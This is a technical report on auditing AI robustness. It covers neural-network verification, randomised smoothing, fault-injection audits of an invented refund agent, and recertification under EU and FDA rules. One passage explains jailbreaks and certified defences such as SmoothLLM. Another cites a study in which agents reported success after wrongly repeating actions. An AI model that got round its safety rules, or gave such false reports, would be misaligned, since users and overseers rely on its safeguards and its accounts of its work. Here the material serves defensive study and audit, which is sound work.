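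With ε = 0.1, the same method gives h₁ ≥ 0.8 and h₂ ≤ 0.4. This guarantees only that the score is at least −0.1, so it doesn't settle whether the property holds. The bound is too pessimistic because h₁ is lowest when x₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is highest when x₁ is 0.7, and no picture has both values of x₁. A better method combines the formulas for h₁ and h₂ before computing a bound. Since x₁ is never below x₂ in this range, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂ and the score simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5. Its lowest value is 0.1, so the property holds.

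With ε = 0.12, x₁ can fall below x₂, so the program has to check two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is at least 2 × 0.28 − 0.5 = 0.06. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.48 + 0.28 − 0.5 = 0.26. Both bounds are positive, which again proves the property. With ε = 0.2, the property fails because the picture x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.2 has a score of −0.1.

Every neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of cases to check, so 20 such neurons give about a million. Good programs rule out many cases at once, but on a large network they may still run out of time and return "unknown". That result is neither evidence of a defect nor a pass.

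### Four properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2

The international standard for such proofs is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), from the series *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. It includes four of the properties in the Spanish guide and sets out what a criterion for each should contain. The examples below are invented.

| Property | Example for the detector | What the criterion should state |
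|---|---|---|
| Stability: the output stays the same | It reports a person at any brightness from 80% to 100% | Range of inputs, range of outputs, expected property |
| Sensitivity: the output moves only so far | The estimated distance to the person shifts by at most 10 cm | Range of inputs, threshold |
| Relevance: the right inputs matter most | Pixels showing the person outweigh the background | Range of inputs, and the expected result or a method for judging it |
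| Reachability: a series of steps can lead to a given state | The press is still moving when somebody reaches it | Starting states, with a model of the surroundings |

Relevance is the hardest property to use as a pass mark. ISO/IEC accepts that experts may disagree about it and that two networks with very different results may both be acceptable. It suggests a vote as one way to settle disagreements. A proof of reachability is only as reliable as its model of the surroundings, including the assumed braking time.

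Most proofs are local, like the tests in the Spanish guide. A global property covers every input in a stated range. It is easier to define when each input has a physical meaning, such as the speed or heading of an aircraft. A single pixel has no such meaning, so it is hard to define the set of all pictures that contain a person.

A supplier who claims to meet "ISO/IEC 24029" should say which part, because the parts differ in status. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that surveys methods. Part 2 has been an international standard since August 2023. ISO/IEC lists Part 3 as a draft on which voting has closed, and the Serbian standards institute's entry dates that stage to 28 April 2026.

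### What size of network the programs can handle

Eleven teams entered 13 programs in VNN-COMP 2026. The previous contest had eight teams, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linked bounds like those in the example with splitting into cases. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main part of the contest, about 94%. The table shows its results on five sets of problems.

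| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Simplified vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly one-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

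Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound. Those in the contest had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

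The traffic-sign result shows that high accuracy in normal tests does not guarantee robustness. Two of the three networks recognised more than 95% of German signs in those tests, yet the winning verifier found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 properties and proved none.

The problem most similar to the person detector used a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, on 52 by 52 pixel pictures. The winner proved 66 of 72 properties, each requiring that at least one box still detect the same object. That is encouraging, but a factory camera produces much larger pictures.

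The 94% does not predict results for a supplier's own network, because several sets deliberately leave out easy cases and the winning team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 sets in the main part.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for networks too large for the proof programs of 2019. Their method, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier because it treats the classifier as a black box:

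1. Add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and classify the noisy copy.
2. Repeat this for a small batch of copies and note which class wins most often.
3. Classify a larger, fresh batch and use the binomial limits from the setting of pass marks to find *p*, a lower limit on that class's true share.
4. If *p* is above one half, calculate the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

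Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. The radius is a distance between pictures: the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the picture by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*. Cohen and colleagues show that the winning class's share then falls, at worst, to

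Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This stays above one half as long as *d* is less than R, so the majority answer cannot change. They also prove that *p* alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

Suppose σ is 0.25, all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, and the accepted error rate is 0.001. Then *p* is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, which gives a radius of about 0.62. With 100,000 copies, all in agreement, the radius would be 0.95, so a hundred times as much computation would increase the radius by about half.

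A radius of 0.62 allows one pixel value to change by nearly 160 levels out of 255. If the change is spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can change by only 0.4 levels.

The guarantee also applies only to the classifier that adds noise and takes a vote, not to the original network that many suppliers sell. The hypothetical detector processes 25 pictures a second, so voting over 1,000 noisy copies of each would take 25,000 network runs a second. If the maker calculated the radius for the voting classifier but installed the original network in the factory, the guarantee doesn't apply there.

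Noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier labeled 67% of pictures correctly, and for 49% its label was both correct and provably stable within a radius of 0.5. They needed more noise for a radius of 3.0, and the two figures fell to 44% and 12%.

### Attempts with language models

Smoothing doesn't transfer easily to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that a word can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Researchers therefore have to invent other kinds of noise.

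SmoothLLM is designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety rules, by altering random characters in a prompt and combining the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least *k* characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this assumption rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually instead of dropping to zero. The paper replaces it with the weaker assumption that the attack fails with at least a stated probability. The new guarantee is more believable, but it depends on measurements of known attacks, and a new attack may behave differently.

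Computation is another obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that standard smoothing needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for large models. The paper studies how the certified radius shrinks with fewer samples.

For the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP, a separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies the list. The ranges in these proofs surround several rewordings of a sentence but also contain combinations of numbers that may match no sentence, so some of the 662 refutations may be harmless. A new rewording could also fall outside the range, where the proof does not apply.

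This work covers small changes to a prompt, so it would not help much with the hypothetical refund agent's main risk, a payment reply that arrives late. A proof is more useful for the agent's ordinary code, where engineers can use established methods to prove that the short check against double payments works for every sequence of requests.

### Checking a proof during an audit

The auditor should first compare the property with the robustness claim. The record should give the size and type of the permitted change, the pictures used, the required answer and the exact model file. The required answer matters because a proof of stability alone may show only that the network repeats the same mistake on every slightly altered picture.

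A program can report that a property is "verified" without having proved it. SobolBox, a VNN-COMP entrant, searches for violations from sampled inputs and may report that a property holds if it finds none. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox gave the right answer for all 60 properties in one set of problems, but an auditor should still treat its passes as test results rather than proofs.

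Programs that attempt proofs can contain bugs. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't show how many false proofs there were. Most of the 955 errors by another program, Agate, probably came from a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. The second-place program had no counted errors, although its developers built it in two months, mostly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8.

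Disagreement between programs doesn't always reveal a mistake. In VNN-COMP, a program called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. Nobody can tell from the contest whether ACT was right, because the designers had removed nearly all pictures with known counterexamples. The auditor should record the program's version and settings, and run it on problems with known answers, such as VNN-COMP's set of 100, half of which have counterexamples.

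Rounding is a subtler problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while both the proof program and the product use rounded numbers. In a close case, the same input may satisfy a property on one computer and violate it on another, which is why Ladner and colleagues specified which software to use for checking counterexamples. The auditor should ask how large each proof's margin is and whether the proof program accounts for rounding. ISO/IEC also warns in the draft of Part 3 that moving a network to different hardware may change its numerical precision and so its robustness. If the maker proved a property for the 32-bit network but installed an 8-bit version, the 8-bit version needs its own proof.

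Finally, the supplier should report how many inputs it tried, because a supplier who showed only the proved ones could truthfully claim a 100% success rate. One VNN-COMP network classified 83.54% of 10,000 small pictures correctly. For changes of up to two brightness levels, the winning verifier proved 66.04% of the pictures and left 6.58% undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Across this network and five others, 2,994 of 60,000 properties remained undecided, and running those alone one after another would take about 35 days.

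### What a proof leaves out and what it can replace

Most of the detector's everyday faults change the image by far more than these guarantees cover. Dust that blocks 20% of the light changes a mid-grey 224-by-224-pixel picture by a distance of about 39, more than 60 times the radius in the smoothing example. Even the mildest noise in the detector's fault tests typically changes pixels by five brightness levels, which exceeds a limit of two.

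A proof can instead describe the disturbance directly. For even darkening, the property could cover every image made by multiplying all the pixels by the same number between 0.8 and 1, so only one number varies. VNN-COMP includes a similar problem with slanted handwritten digits, and six programs settled all 72 properties. However, another neural network generates the slanted digits, so the proof covers only the changes that network can produce. Real dust is often uneven, so proving robustness to even darkening would not prove robustness to dust.

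Such properties can still be narrow. One set of 100 covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, and the winner still refuted six of those properties. A camera above a working press probably shakes much more than that.

A local proof also doesn't cover pictures that nobody examined. The detector receives 90,000 new pictures an hour, and proofs about 10,000 stored ones can only estimate the share of new ones that would be stable, with the same sampling uncertainty as a measured failure rate. Nor does the proof cover faults elsewhere in the system. If the picture freezes while the floor is empty, for example, the network's answer "nobody" can be provably stable even after someone walks in.

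Defenders of formal methods reply that no test can match a proof within the proof's scope. If each colour value in a 32-by-32-pixel picture can change by up to two brightness levels, there are about 5³⁰⁷² possible pictures, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Random tests would examine almost none of them and could miss the rare failure that an attacker looks for. For a network with a few physical inputs, such as one that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, a proof can cover every situation in a stated range.

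An auditor can accept a proof in place of tests for the same property. If the maker has proved that the system's result for a stored picture stays the same under any change of up to two levels, the auditor can drop the tests that make smaller random changes to that picture and use the time to test for dust, frozen pictures and problems with the brake.

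## Turning fault-test results into audit findings

An auditor has to decide whether the results of a fault-test campaign support the claim. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) divide an audit into five steps: scoping, submission of documents, verification of the evidence, a published report, and certification. All of them were affiliated with BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, and they used the framework for bias audits of hiring software in New York City. This report adds fault tests to their steps.

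Suppose the supplier of the invented refund agent wants a certificate that late replies from the payment service do not lead to double payments. To pass, the test must show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of late replies lead to a second payment. This is a looser standard than the 500 clean runs in the earlier claim.

### Scoping and submission

The question of the auditor's independence arises before the audit starts. Lam and colleagues accept either an auditor who has no contract with the audited company or one the company pays under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. Owotogbe and colleagues want the audit to state who chose the auditor, who pays, and whether the auditor ever helped to build or run the system. For example, an auditor who advised the supplier on its retry rules last year should not do this audit.

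During scoping, the auditor learns how the system works from a questionnaire or interviews. In a robustness audit, the auditor and supplier should also agree at this stage on the claim, the fault list, the pass marks and the parts the auditor may disturb. The auditor should approve the fault list before seeing any results, so that the supplier can't drop a fault that the agent has already failed. *AI Assessment in Practice* (Forster, Schilling and colleagues) describes a similar division of work in the Swiss scheme developed with CertX, in which the applicant writes the first risk assessment and the certifier verifies it. The supplier knows the product best, so it makes sense for the supplier to draft the list and the auditor to check it for omissions.

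The supplier submits its test plan, results and logs. The auditor forms a preliminary opinion on each criterion and asks for more evidence where needed. Recomputing every reported figure from the raw outcomes takes little effort at this stage and covers all the tests rather than a sample. The auditor cannot do this if the supplier can provide only a summary, such as "99% of refunds correct".

### Reviewing, watching or repeating the tests

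Verification establishes whether the evidence is true. Lam and colleagues mention verifying it by examining communication logs and by watching someone repeat a calculation. For fault tests, the auditor can choose one of three arrangements or combine them.

| Arrangement | Cost | Access needed | Independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the provider's campaign | Lowest; mostly reading | Plan, raw outcomes, logs | Low: the provider chooses, runs and records every test | Runs missing from the records are hard to detect |
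| Watch the provider run tests | Moderate; staff and equipment for each session | Entry to the test installation, direct view of the results | Medium: the auditor can choose the fault, but the provider operates the system | The provider may prepare the installation specially |
| Run an independent campaign | Highest; tools, staff and often weeks of work | Control of a test installation and the fault injector | High: the provider has no part in the result | The auditor ends up judging their own tests |

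Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping, but they base their procedure on reviewing the provider's evidence. They expect this to be more efficient, and they argue that auditors who test a system themselves may lack the distance to judge their own tests. That lack of distance is fairly easy to remedy, since a colleague who took no part in the tests can review them. It is harder to compensate for failures the provider left out, because reading more of the same records may not reveal them.

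Most robustness audits should therefore combine the arrangements. The auditor reads all the results, repeats or watches some of the tests, and adds a few faults that the supplier has not seen. If the agent fails a test with one of the added faults, the auditor may have a finding against both the agent and the fault list.

The right mixture depends on how much time and labour each run takes. A computer can repeat 300 refunds overnight, so the auditor of the refund agent can probably repeat most of the campaign. Each trial of the hypothetical person detector needs a person or dummy to approach a press, so the auditor may watch only a few dozen. The auditor should confirm which version is running before such a session and wait until the day to name the fault, then copy the raw log before anyone processes it.

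### Choosing which tests to repeat

Suppose the supplier reports on 20 faults, the auditor has time to repeat five, and two of the reports are wrong. If the auditor picks five at random, the chance of missing both wrong reports is

C(18, 5) / C(20, 5) = (15 × 14) / (20 × 19) ≈ 55%

Repeating ten tests lowers this to 24%, and the auditor would have to repeat 16 to bring it below 5%. A small sample is therefore weak evidence that all the reports are right. The auditor should always repeat the tests whose failure would do the most harm, choose the others at random after the supplier has submitted its results, and extend the sample if any result differs from the supplier's.

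The auditor may also have to repeat a test with fewer runs than the supplier used. Suppose the supplier reports no double payments in 300 runs, and the auditor does only 30. If the true rate were 10%, all 30 runs would be clean only 4% of the time, so the check would probably expose a badly wrong report. If the true rate were 2%, all 30 would be clean 55% of the time. Thirty clean runs are therefore some evidence that the supplier reported honestly, but the evidence for the 1% mark still comes mainly from the supplier's 300 runs.

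### The evidence record

Another auditor should be able to repeat a test from its record. The entries below are for the late-reply test in the invented example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and pass mark | At most one payment per order; double payments under 1% at 95% confidence |
| System version | Refund agent 1.8, with its build number and instruction file |
| Model version | Supplier's dated model name; same temperature as in the product |
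| Fault | Payment completed, reply withheld |
| Place | Between the payment service and the agent |
| Timing | First payment request in each run; reply held for 30 seconds |
| Settings | Injector version; agent stops waiting after 10 seconds |
| Number of runs | 300 planned and 300 completed, each with a different order |
| Proof that the fault occurred | Injector entry for each run, matched to the payment ledger |
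| Raw outcomes | 294 single payments, 6 double payments |
| Logs | Messages, tool calls and ledger, in storage that neither agent nor supplier can alter |
| Deviations | 12 runs moved from night to morning because of server maintenance |

It is easy to forget to keep proof that a fault occurred. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, the injector records each fault's type, location and affected step separately from the agent's own trace. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) shows why this is useful. In its original experiments on agents' tool calls, the records did not distinguish lost replies from late ones. Xu left those results as unknown, added receipts to the fault injector and ran a separate supplement. An auditor should treat results without receipts the same way.

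Xu also saved the analysis plan before the runs and reported that the Linux tests ran on a rented cloud machine instead of the planned local one. The dates come from the project's own files, so outsiders have to trust them. An auditor can avoid this problem by keeping a dated copy of the supplier's plan from the scoping stage.

### Six double payments in 300 runs

The refund agent paid twice in 2% of its runs. The exact binomial upper bound on the true rate is about 3.9%, above the 1% threshold, so the agent fails the criterion.

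The supplier might correctly object that an agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would make six or more double payments in about 8% of such tests. The result therefore does not firmly establish a rate above 1%. However, the supplier has to show that the rate is below 1%, and a result with six failures is far from showing that. The auditor should therefore write that the evidence does not support the claim, rather than that the agent exceeds the limit.

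All six logs show the same sequence. The agent requests a refund of €45, and the payment service pays it a second later. After ten seconds without a reply, the agent checks the payment's status with the service, which finds no payment. The agent then sends a new request with a new number, and the service pays again. The customer receives €90 in total, along with a message about a €45 refund.

The status answer was wrong because the service reads it from a copy of the ledger. The copy is usually a second behind, but in these six runs it was more than ten seconds behind.

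### Tracing the cause across layers

Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to check whether a failure comes from several parts acting together, by reproducing it and seeing whether the evidence fits the proposed cause. The tester deliberately keeps the ledger copy 15 seconds behind, and the agent pays twice in 39 of 40 runs. With an up-to-date copy, it pays twice in none of 40 runs. The tester then replaces the language model, which triggered the retry, with a short script that follows the same retry rule. The script also pays twice when the copy is old, so a better model would probably not solve the problem.

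The duplicate refund required an outdated status answer, a new number for every attempt, and a payment service that treats each number as a new refund. Of these, the supplier controls only the numbering.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, found a similar pattern in experiments with agents whose requests timed out. When an immediate check could reveal what had happened, frontier models told to act exactly once repeated only 0.5% of the actions whose confirmation was lost. They repeated the action in 56% of episodes when the first request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network had delivered it twice. Li also proves that checking alone cannot guarantee a single action if the first request may take effect arbitrarily late. The agent reported success in 90% of the episodes with a repeated action, which is another reason to count payments in the ledger.

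The same double payment would mean something different if the agent had seen a correct status answer and ignored it. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined this distinction in *SSCBench*, across 1,191 runs with injected faults. In 44 runs, the agent relied on false information and saw evidence against it at some point. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in the other 27. Only the 17 can support a finding that the agent had the evidence in time and still made the mistake. Automated log analysis could detect that an agent had relied on false information, but it did not reliably identify when this began. With only six failures, the auditor should read the logs personally.

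### Grading the nonconformity

Certifiers of management systems usually grade a nonconformity as major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise as minor. An auditor of a product can adapt this by asking whether the problem undermines the certified claim. The double payments undermine it, so the nonconformity is major and the certifier cannot issue the certificate until the supplier resolves it. Three log entries without a timestamp would be minor if other records showed when the events happened.

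The supplier may ask for a lower grade because the sums are small. If one payment reply in 500 is late and 2% of late replies lead to a double payment, the shop pays one refund in 25,000 twice. At 100 refunds an hour, that is about one double payment every ten days, and no refund exceeds €200. This could have been a good argument for a looser pass mark during scoping, but accepting it after the test would let the supplier change the mark once it knows the result.

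Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording each problem's status, the action required and the evidence that resolved it. An ordinary issue tracker is enough, and Forster and colleagues use one, Jira, to manage the whole certification scheme. For the double payments, the record should contain separate actions for the supplier, which has to remove the cause, and the shop, which has to search its live ledger for customers it has already paid twice. The search also gives the auditor a rough idea of how often the fault occurs outside the test.

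### Adding a safeguard and testing again

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a fixed identifier that the agent's software attaches to every attempt at the same refund. A payment service that supports these keys recognises the second attempt and returns the first result without paying again. Li found that offering a key with every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%, because agents used keys when they were available. The supplier can do better by having ordinary code attach the key instead of leaving that to the language model.

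A system can prevent a second payment without establishing whether the first one went through. Xu tested this with a controlled database in place of a real outside service. A version with all the safeguards repeated none of 200 actions after crashes and repeated requests, whereas each of three simpler versions repeated 117. When Xu kept the duplicate protection but turned off the step that looks up what happened after a crash, no actions were duplicated, but all 100 interrupted actions remained unresolved. For a shop, that could mean 100 customers waiting for an answer. The retest should therefore also count the actions whose outcomes remain unresolved.

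Xu's version with the full set of safeguards handled about one-seventh as many actions in the same time as the least protected version. It also did not complete any action without a saved record, so 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved when Xu made saving fail. The work is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers one program on single machines, so these figures may not apply to a refund agent. They are still a good reason to repeat the load test after adding a safeguard.

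In the invented example, the supplier adds a key based on the order number and releases version 1.8.1. The tester uses 300 new orders and, now that the cause is known, holds the ledger copy 15 seconds behind in every run. Version 1.8 would have paid twice almost every time here, but version 1.8.1 never does so in the test. This puts the upper limit on the rate of double payments just under 1%, even when the status answer is always outdated. *AgentCheck* and similar tools can help with before-and-after comparisons because they record each run and apply a chosen fault.

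The tester also tries four similar faults, with 300 runs each: a reply that never arrives, a reply that arrives close to the ten-second limit, a restart of the agent just after the payment, and a request that the network delivers twice. None leads to a double payment. In a further check, however, the tester finds a new problem. When a customer returns two items from one order on different days, the payment service treats the second refund as a repeat of the first and pays nothing.

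The claim contained this mistake too, because "one payment per order" rules out a legitimate second refund. The supplier and the auditor change the claim to "one payment per return" and record why. The supplier then bases the key on the return number in version 1.8.2, and the tester repeats the whole set of tests, because the results for 1.8.1 no longer apply to the product. Version 1.8.2 passes every test, and the auditor closes the nonconformity. The six double payments stay in the file as results for version 1.8.

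### Linking the results to the claim

Even a complete set of clean runs supports the claim only if several other statements are true. An assurance case is a written argument that sets out these statements, the evidence for each, and the remaining doubts. Part of the case for the refund agent could look like this.

| Statement | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The fault list includes the important ways a payment reply can go wrong | Data-path review, incident records, the auditor's own faults | A kind of fault that nobody has met |
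| Each planned fault really occurred | Injector's record, matched to the ledger | The injector and ledger clocks may differ |
| Each fault leads to double payments in under 1% of cases | 300 clean runs per fault | Live orders may differ from test orders |
| The live payment service handles keys like the test copy | Contract, supplier's documentation, one small live refund sent twice | The service may change without notice |
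| The service keeps each key longer than the agent keeps trying | Keys kept for seven days; agent stops after one | Somebody may change either setting |

The table makes it easier to see what follows when a piece of evidence fails. If the payment service starts deleting keys after an hour, the results of the 300 clean runs are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim about the live system.

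An assurance case can also make a weak argument look tidy, especially when its author has looked only for supporting evidence. The auditor should ask someone outside the supplier's team to challenge each statement, and should record the objections even if the supplier has answered them.

### Failures that nobody can explain or repeat

Suppose the agent sends nothing in one of the 300 runs, and its log simply ends. The tester repeats the case 200 times without seeing this again. The supplier calls it a glitch and asks the auditor to leave it out.

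A fault that occurs once in 300 runs has about a 51% chance of not appearing in the next 200, so 200 clean repeats are weak evidence that it has gone. The auditor should count the run in which the fault appeared as a failure unless there is evidence that the test equipment caused it, such as a record of a power cut in the laboratory. If there is such evidence, the tester can replace the run, and the report should mention the replacement.

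Waiting for the failure to recur is usually a poor use of time. According to *When Messages Go Wrong*, many communication faults are too rare or too dependent on timing for testers to reproduce by waiting, which is a main reason for injecting them. The tester can inject each suspected cause as a separate fault, for example by stopping the agent at ten different points in a refund and comparing where the logs end.

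The auditor also needs a rule for runs with an unknown outcome. Xu reports them separately and marks the affected comparisons as incomplete. For a pass mark, the cautious choice is to count them as failures. If 297 runs are clean and three have an unknown outcome, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 2.6%, so the agent does not pass at 1%. The auditor can revise the count if the supplier recovers the missing ledger entries and they show that each payment was made only once.

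Sometimes the cause of a failure remains unknown after investigation. If the failure could have caused serious harm, the certifier should withhold the certificate even when the number of failures is within the limit. If the harm would be minor, the certifier can issue it, provided that the report describes the failure and the supplier watches for it in operation.

### The report and the certificate

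According to Lam and colleagues, the published report should at least state whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. It can also cover the scope, the auditor's independence, the level of assurance and the work performed. The supplier may read a draft to correct factual errors and important omissions. The refund agent's supplier could point out a wrong version number, but could not ask the auditor to remove the six double payments from the report. Someone who did not run the tests should then decide whether to issue the certificate.

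The scope sentence has to carry the limits of the evidence, because many buyers will read nothing else. For the invented agent, it could read:

> Refund agent 1.8.2, with the model, instructions and payment interface listed in Annex A, made no second payment for the same return in 300 test runs of each of the five payment faults in Annex B. The tests covered refunds of up to €200 in English, at up to 100 requests an hour. This certificate excludes fraud, complete outages, faults inside the language-model supplier's systems, payment services that keep keys for less than seven days, and all other versions of the agent.

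The sentence is long, but a shop can check every part of it against its own situation. For example, a shop that gives €500 refunds can see at once that the tests did not cover them.

### The plan to use chaos engineering in Deloitte's audits

Doctoral research at Tilburg University aims to bring such tests into commercial audits. Owotogbe (2025) set out the plan that May in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering*. The plan begins with a review of published work and existing tools, then a framework for injecting faults into systems of several language-model agents. In the last stage, Owotogbe intends to work with Deloitte, the professional services firm, to test the framework, establish certification criteria and recommend how Deloitte could include chaos engineering in its system audits. The project is due to end in December 2028.

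The results published so far come from the preparatory work. Owotogbe first completed a literature review. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, then examined how 1,275 public software projects use ten chaos-engineering tools. The 44 audit requirements and the fault tests on tool calls followed in 2026. Tilburg University's *Joshua Owotogbe* profile page confirms the collaboration with Deloitte but reports no findings from it. Neither Owotogbe nor Deloitte appears to have published results from an audit that used chaos engineering, or certification criteria tested in such an audit.

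When results appear, readers should look at how the researchers obtained them. The plan relies on action research, in which researchers and a company work on a practical problem together and improve the method as they go. This is a sensible way to develop an audit procedure, but people who helped build one are not well placed to judge it. Deloitte also helped fund the study of audit requirements, although Owotogbe and colleagues state that it had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. They suggest a more demanding test for their requirements, in which several auditors assess the same system, some with the requirements and some without, and compare their findings. The same design would show whether fault injection helps auditors find problems they would otherwise miss.

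## Keeping a certificate valid after the system changes

The certificate for the invented refund agent specifies version 1.8.2, one dated version of a language model, one set of instructions and one payment interface. If the supplier edits the instructions a month later, the 300 clean runs for each fault come from an agent that the shop no longer uses. Those results may still be a good guide to the new agent, but somebody has to check whether they are.

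A result can also stop applying when the software hasn't changed. In an earlier example, the hypothetical person detector met a limit of 0.5% on its overall miss rate because its lens was dusty only 2% of the time. If the factory starts cutting a dustier material, the lens might be dusty 10% of the time. With the same miss rates of 0.1% through a clean lens and 5% through a dusty one, the overall rate rises to 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, which exceeds the limit. Schweighofer and colleagues explain that test data can predict later performance only by assuming that both come from the same unchanging process.

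A change to one product can impair another that relies on its output. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that links four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk from surgery, and a ward alarm uses the estimate to set its sensitivity. The risk system's vendor retrains it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The alarm may now receive scores outside the range its own vendor tested, and so perform worse although nobody has changed it. The auditor should therefore record which outside systems supply inputs to the certified product.

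### Deciding what to test again

A new audit is necessary when the claim, the system boundary or the fault list no longer fits the product. If all three still fit but the change affects something a test depended on, repeating part of the fault tests is enough. The supplier can skip new tests if it can show that the change affects nothing the tests depended on. The table applies this rule to the two invented systems.

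| What changes | No new tests | Repeat part of the fault tests | New audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same file, confirmed by its digital fingerprint | Retraining on more pictures of the same kind | A network that also has to recognise vehicles |
| Prompts | New footer that the model never reads | Reworded refund rules | Permission to issue vouchers |
| Outside model | New price | New dated version | A model that makes payments through a new route |
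| Tools | New report that the agent never requests | New data format or time limit | Second payment service |
| Hardware | Identical replacement cable | Slower computer or new lens | Heat sensor instead of a camera |
| Users | More customers, within the tested load | Different mix of requests, within the claim | Children near the press |
| Data | New orders of the usual kind | Dust more often, within the tested strength | Orders from a company with different return rules |

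Repeating only some tests has a precedent in EU product law. Schnurr notes that under the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to product rules, manufacturers need not repeat tests of aspects that a modification does not affect. A reviewer can often trace those aspects in ordinary code, but nobody can say in advance which pictures will produce different outputs after a network is retrained. The detector's maker should therefore repeat every test that involves the network, but can keep its measurements of the brake.

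### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems. Under Article 3(23), a "substantial modification" is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

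The definition of a substantial modification gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly in the first assessment, and Schnurr calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice. For systems that go on learning after release, Article 43(4) also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. A certifier should reject an entry such as "improvements to the model", which would cover almost anything.

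The line between an update and a substantial modification is still unclear. According to Schnurr, the EU's AI Office had yet to issue its guidelines on the subject in June 2026. The Commission had published draft guidelines in May, but Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that these cover only which systems are high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft classifies linked systems as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. That rule would not settle which vendor has to retest the hospital's alarm.

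The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, contains a similar definition, so the detector's maker may encounter the concept before the postponed high-risk duties apply.

Small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose the detector misses 0.05% of people in dust, and each of five updates adds 0.02 percentage points. The rate ends at 0.15%, above the permitted 0.1%. In a test of 3,000 approaches, the first update raises expected misses from 1.5 to 2.1, a difference too small to detect reliably. Each new version should have to meet the original pass mark, because comparing it only with its predecessor would let the decline continue.

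Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether minor updates have together become substantial, while keeping routine changes outside the regime. CERRE, the think tank that published Schnurr's paper, acknowledges support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from fewer reassessments. The periodic check is still a sensible safeguard.

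### Change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get future changes approved together with the product. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new submission for each. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

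The FDA first finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans on 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current text dates from August 2025. FDA guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities, according to an agency statement quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens.

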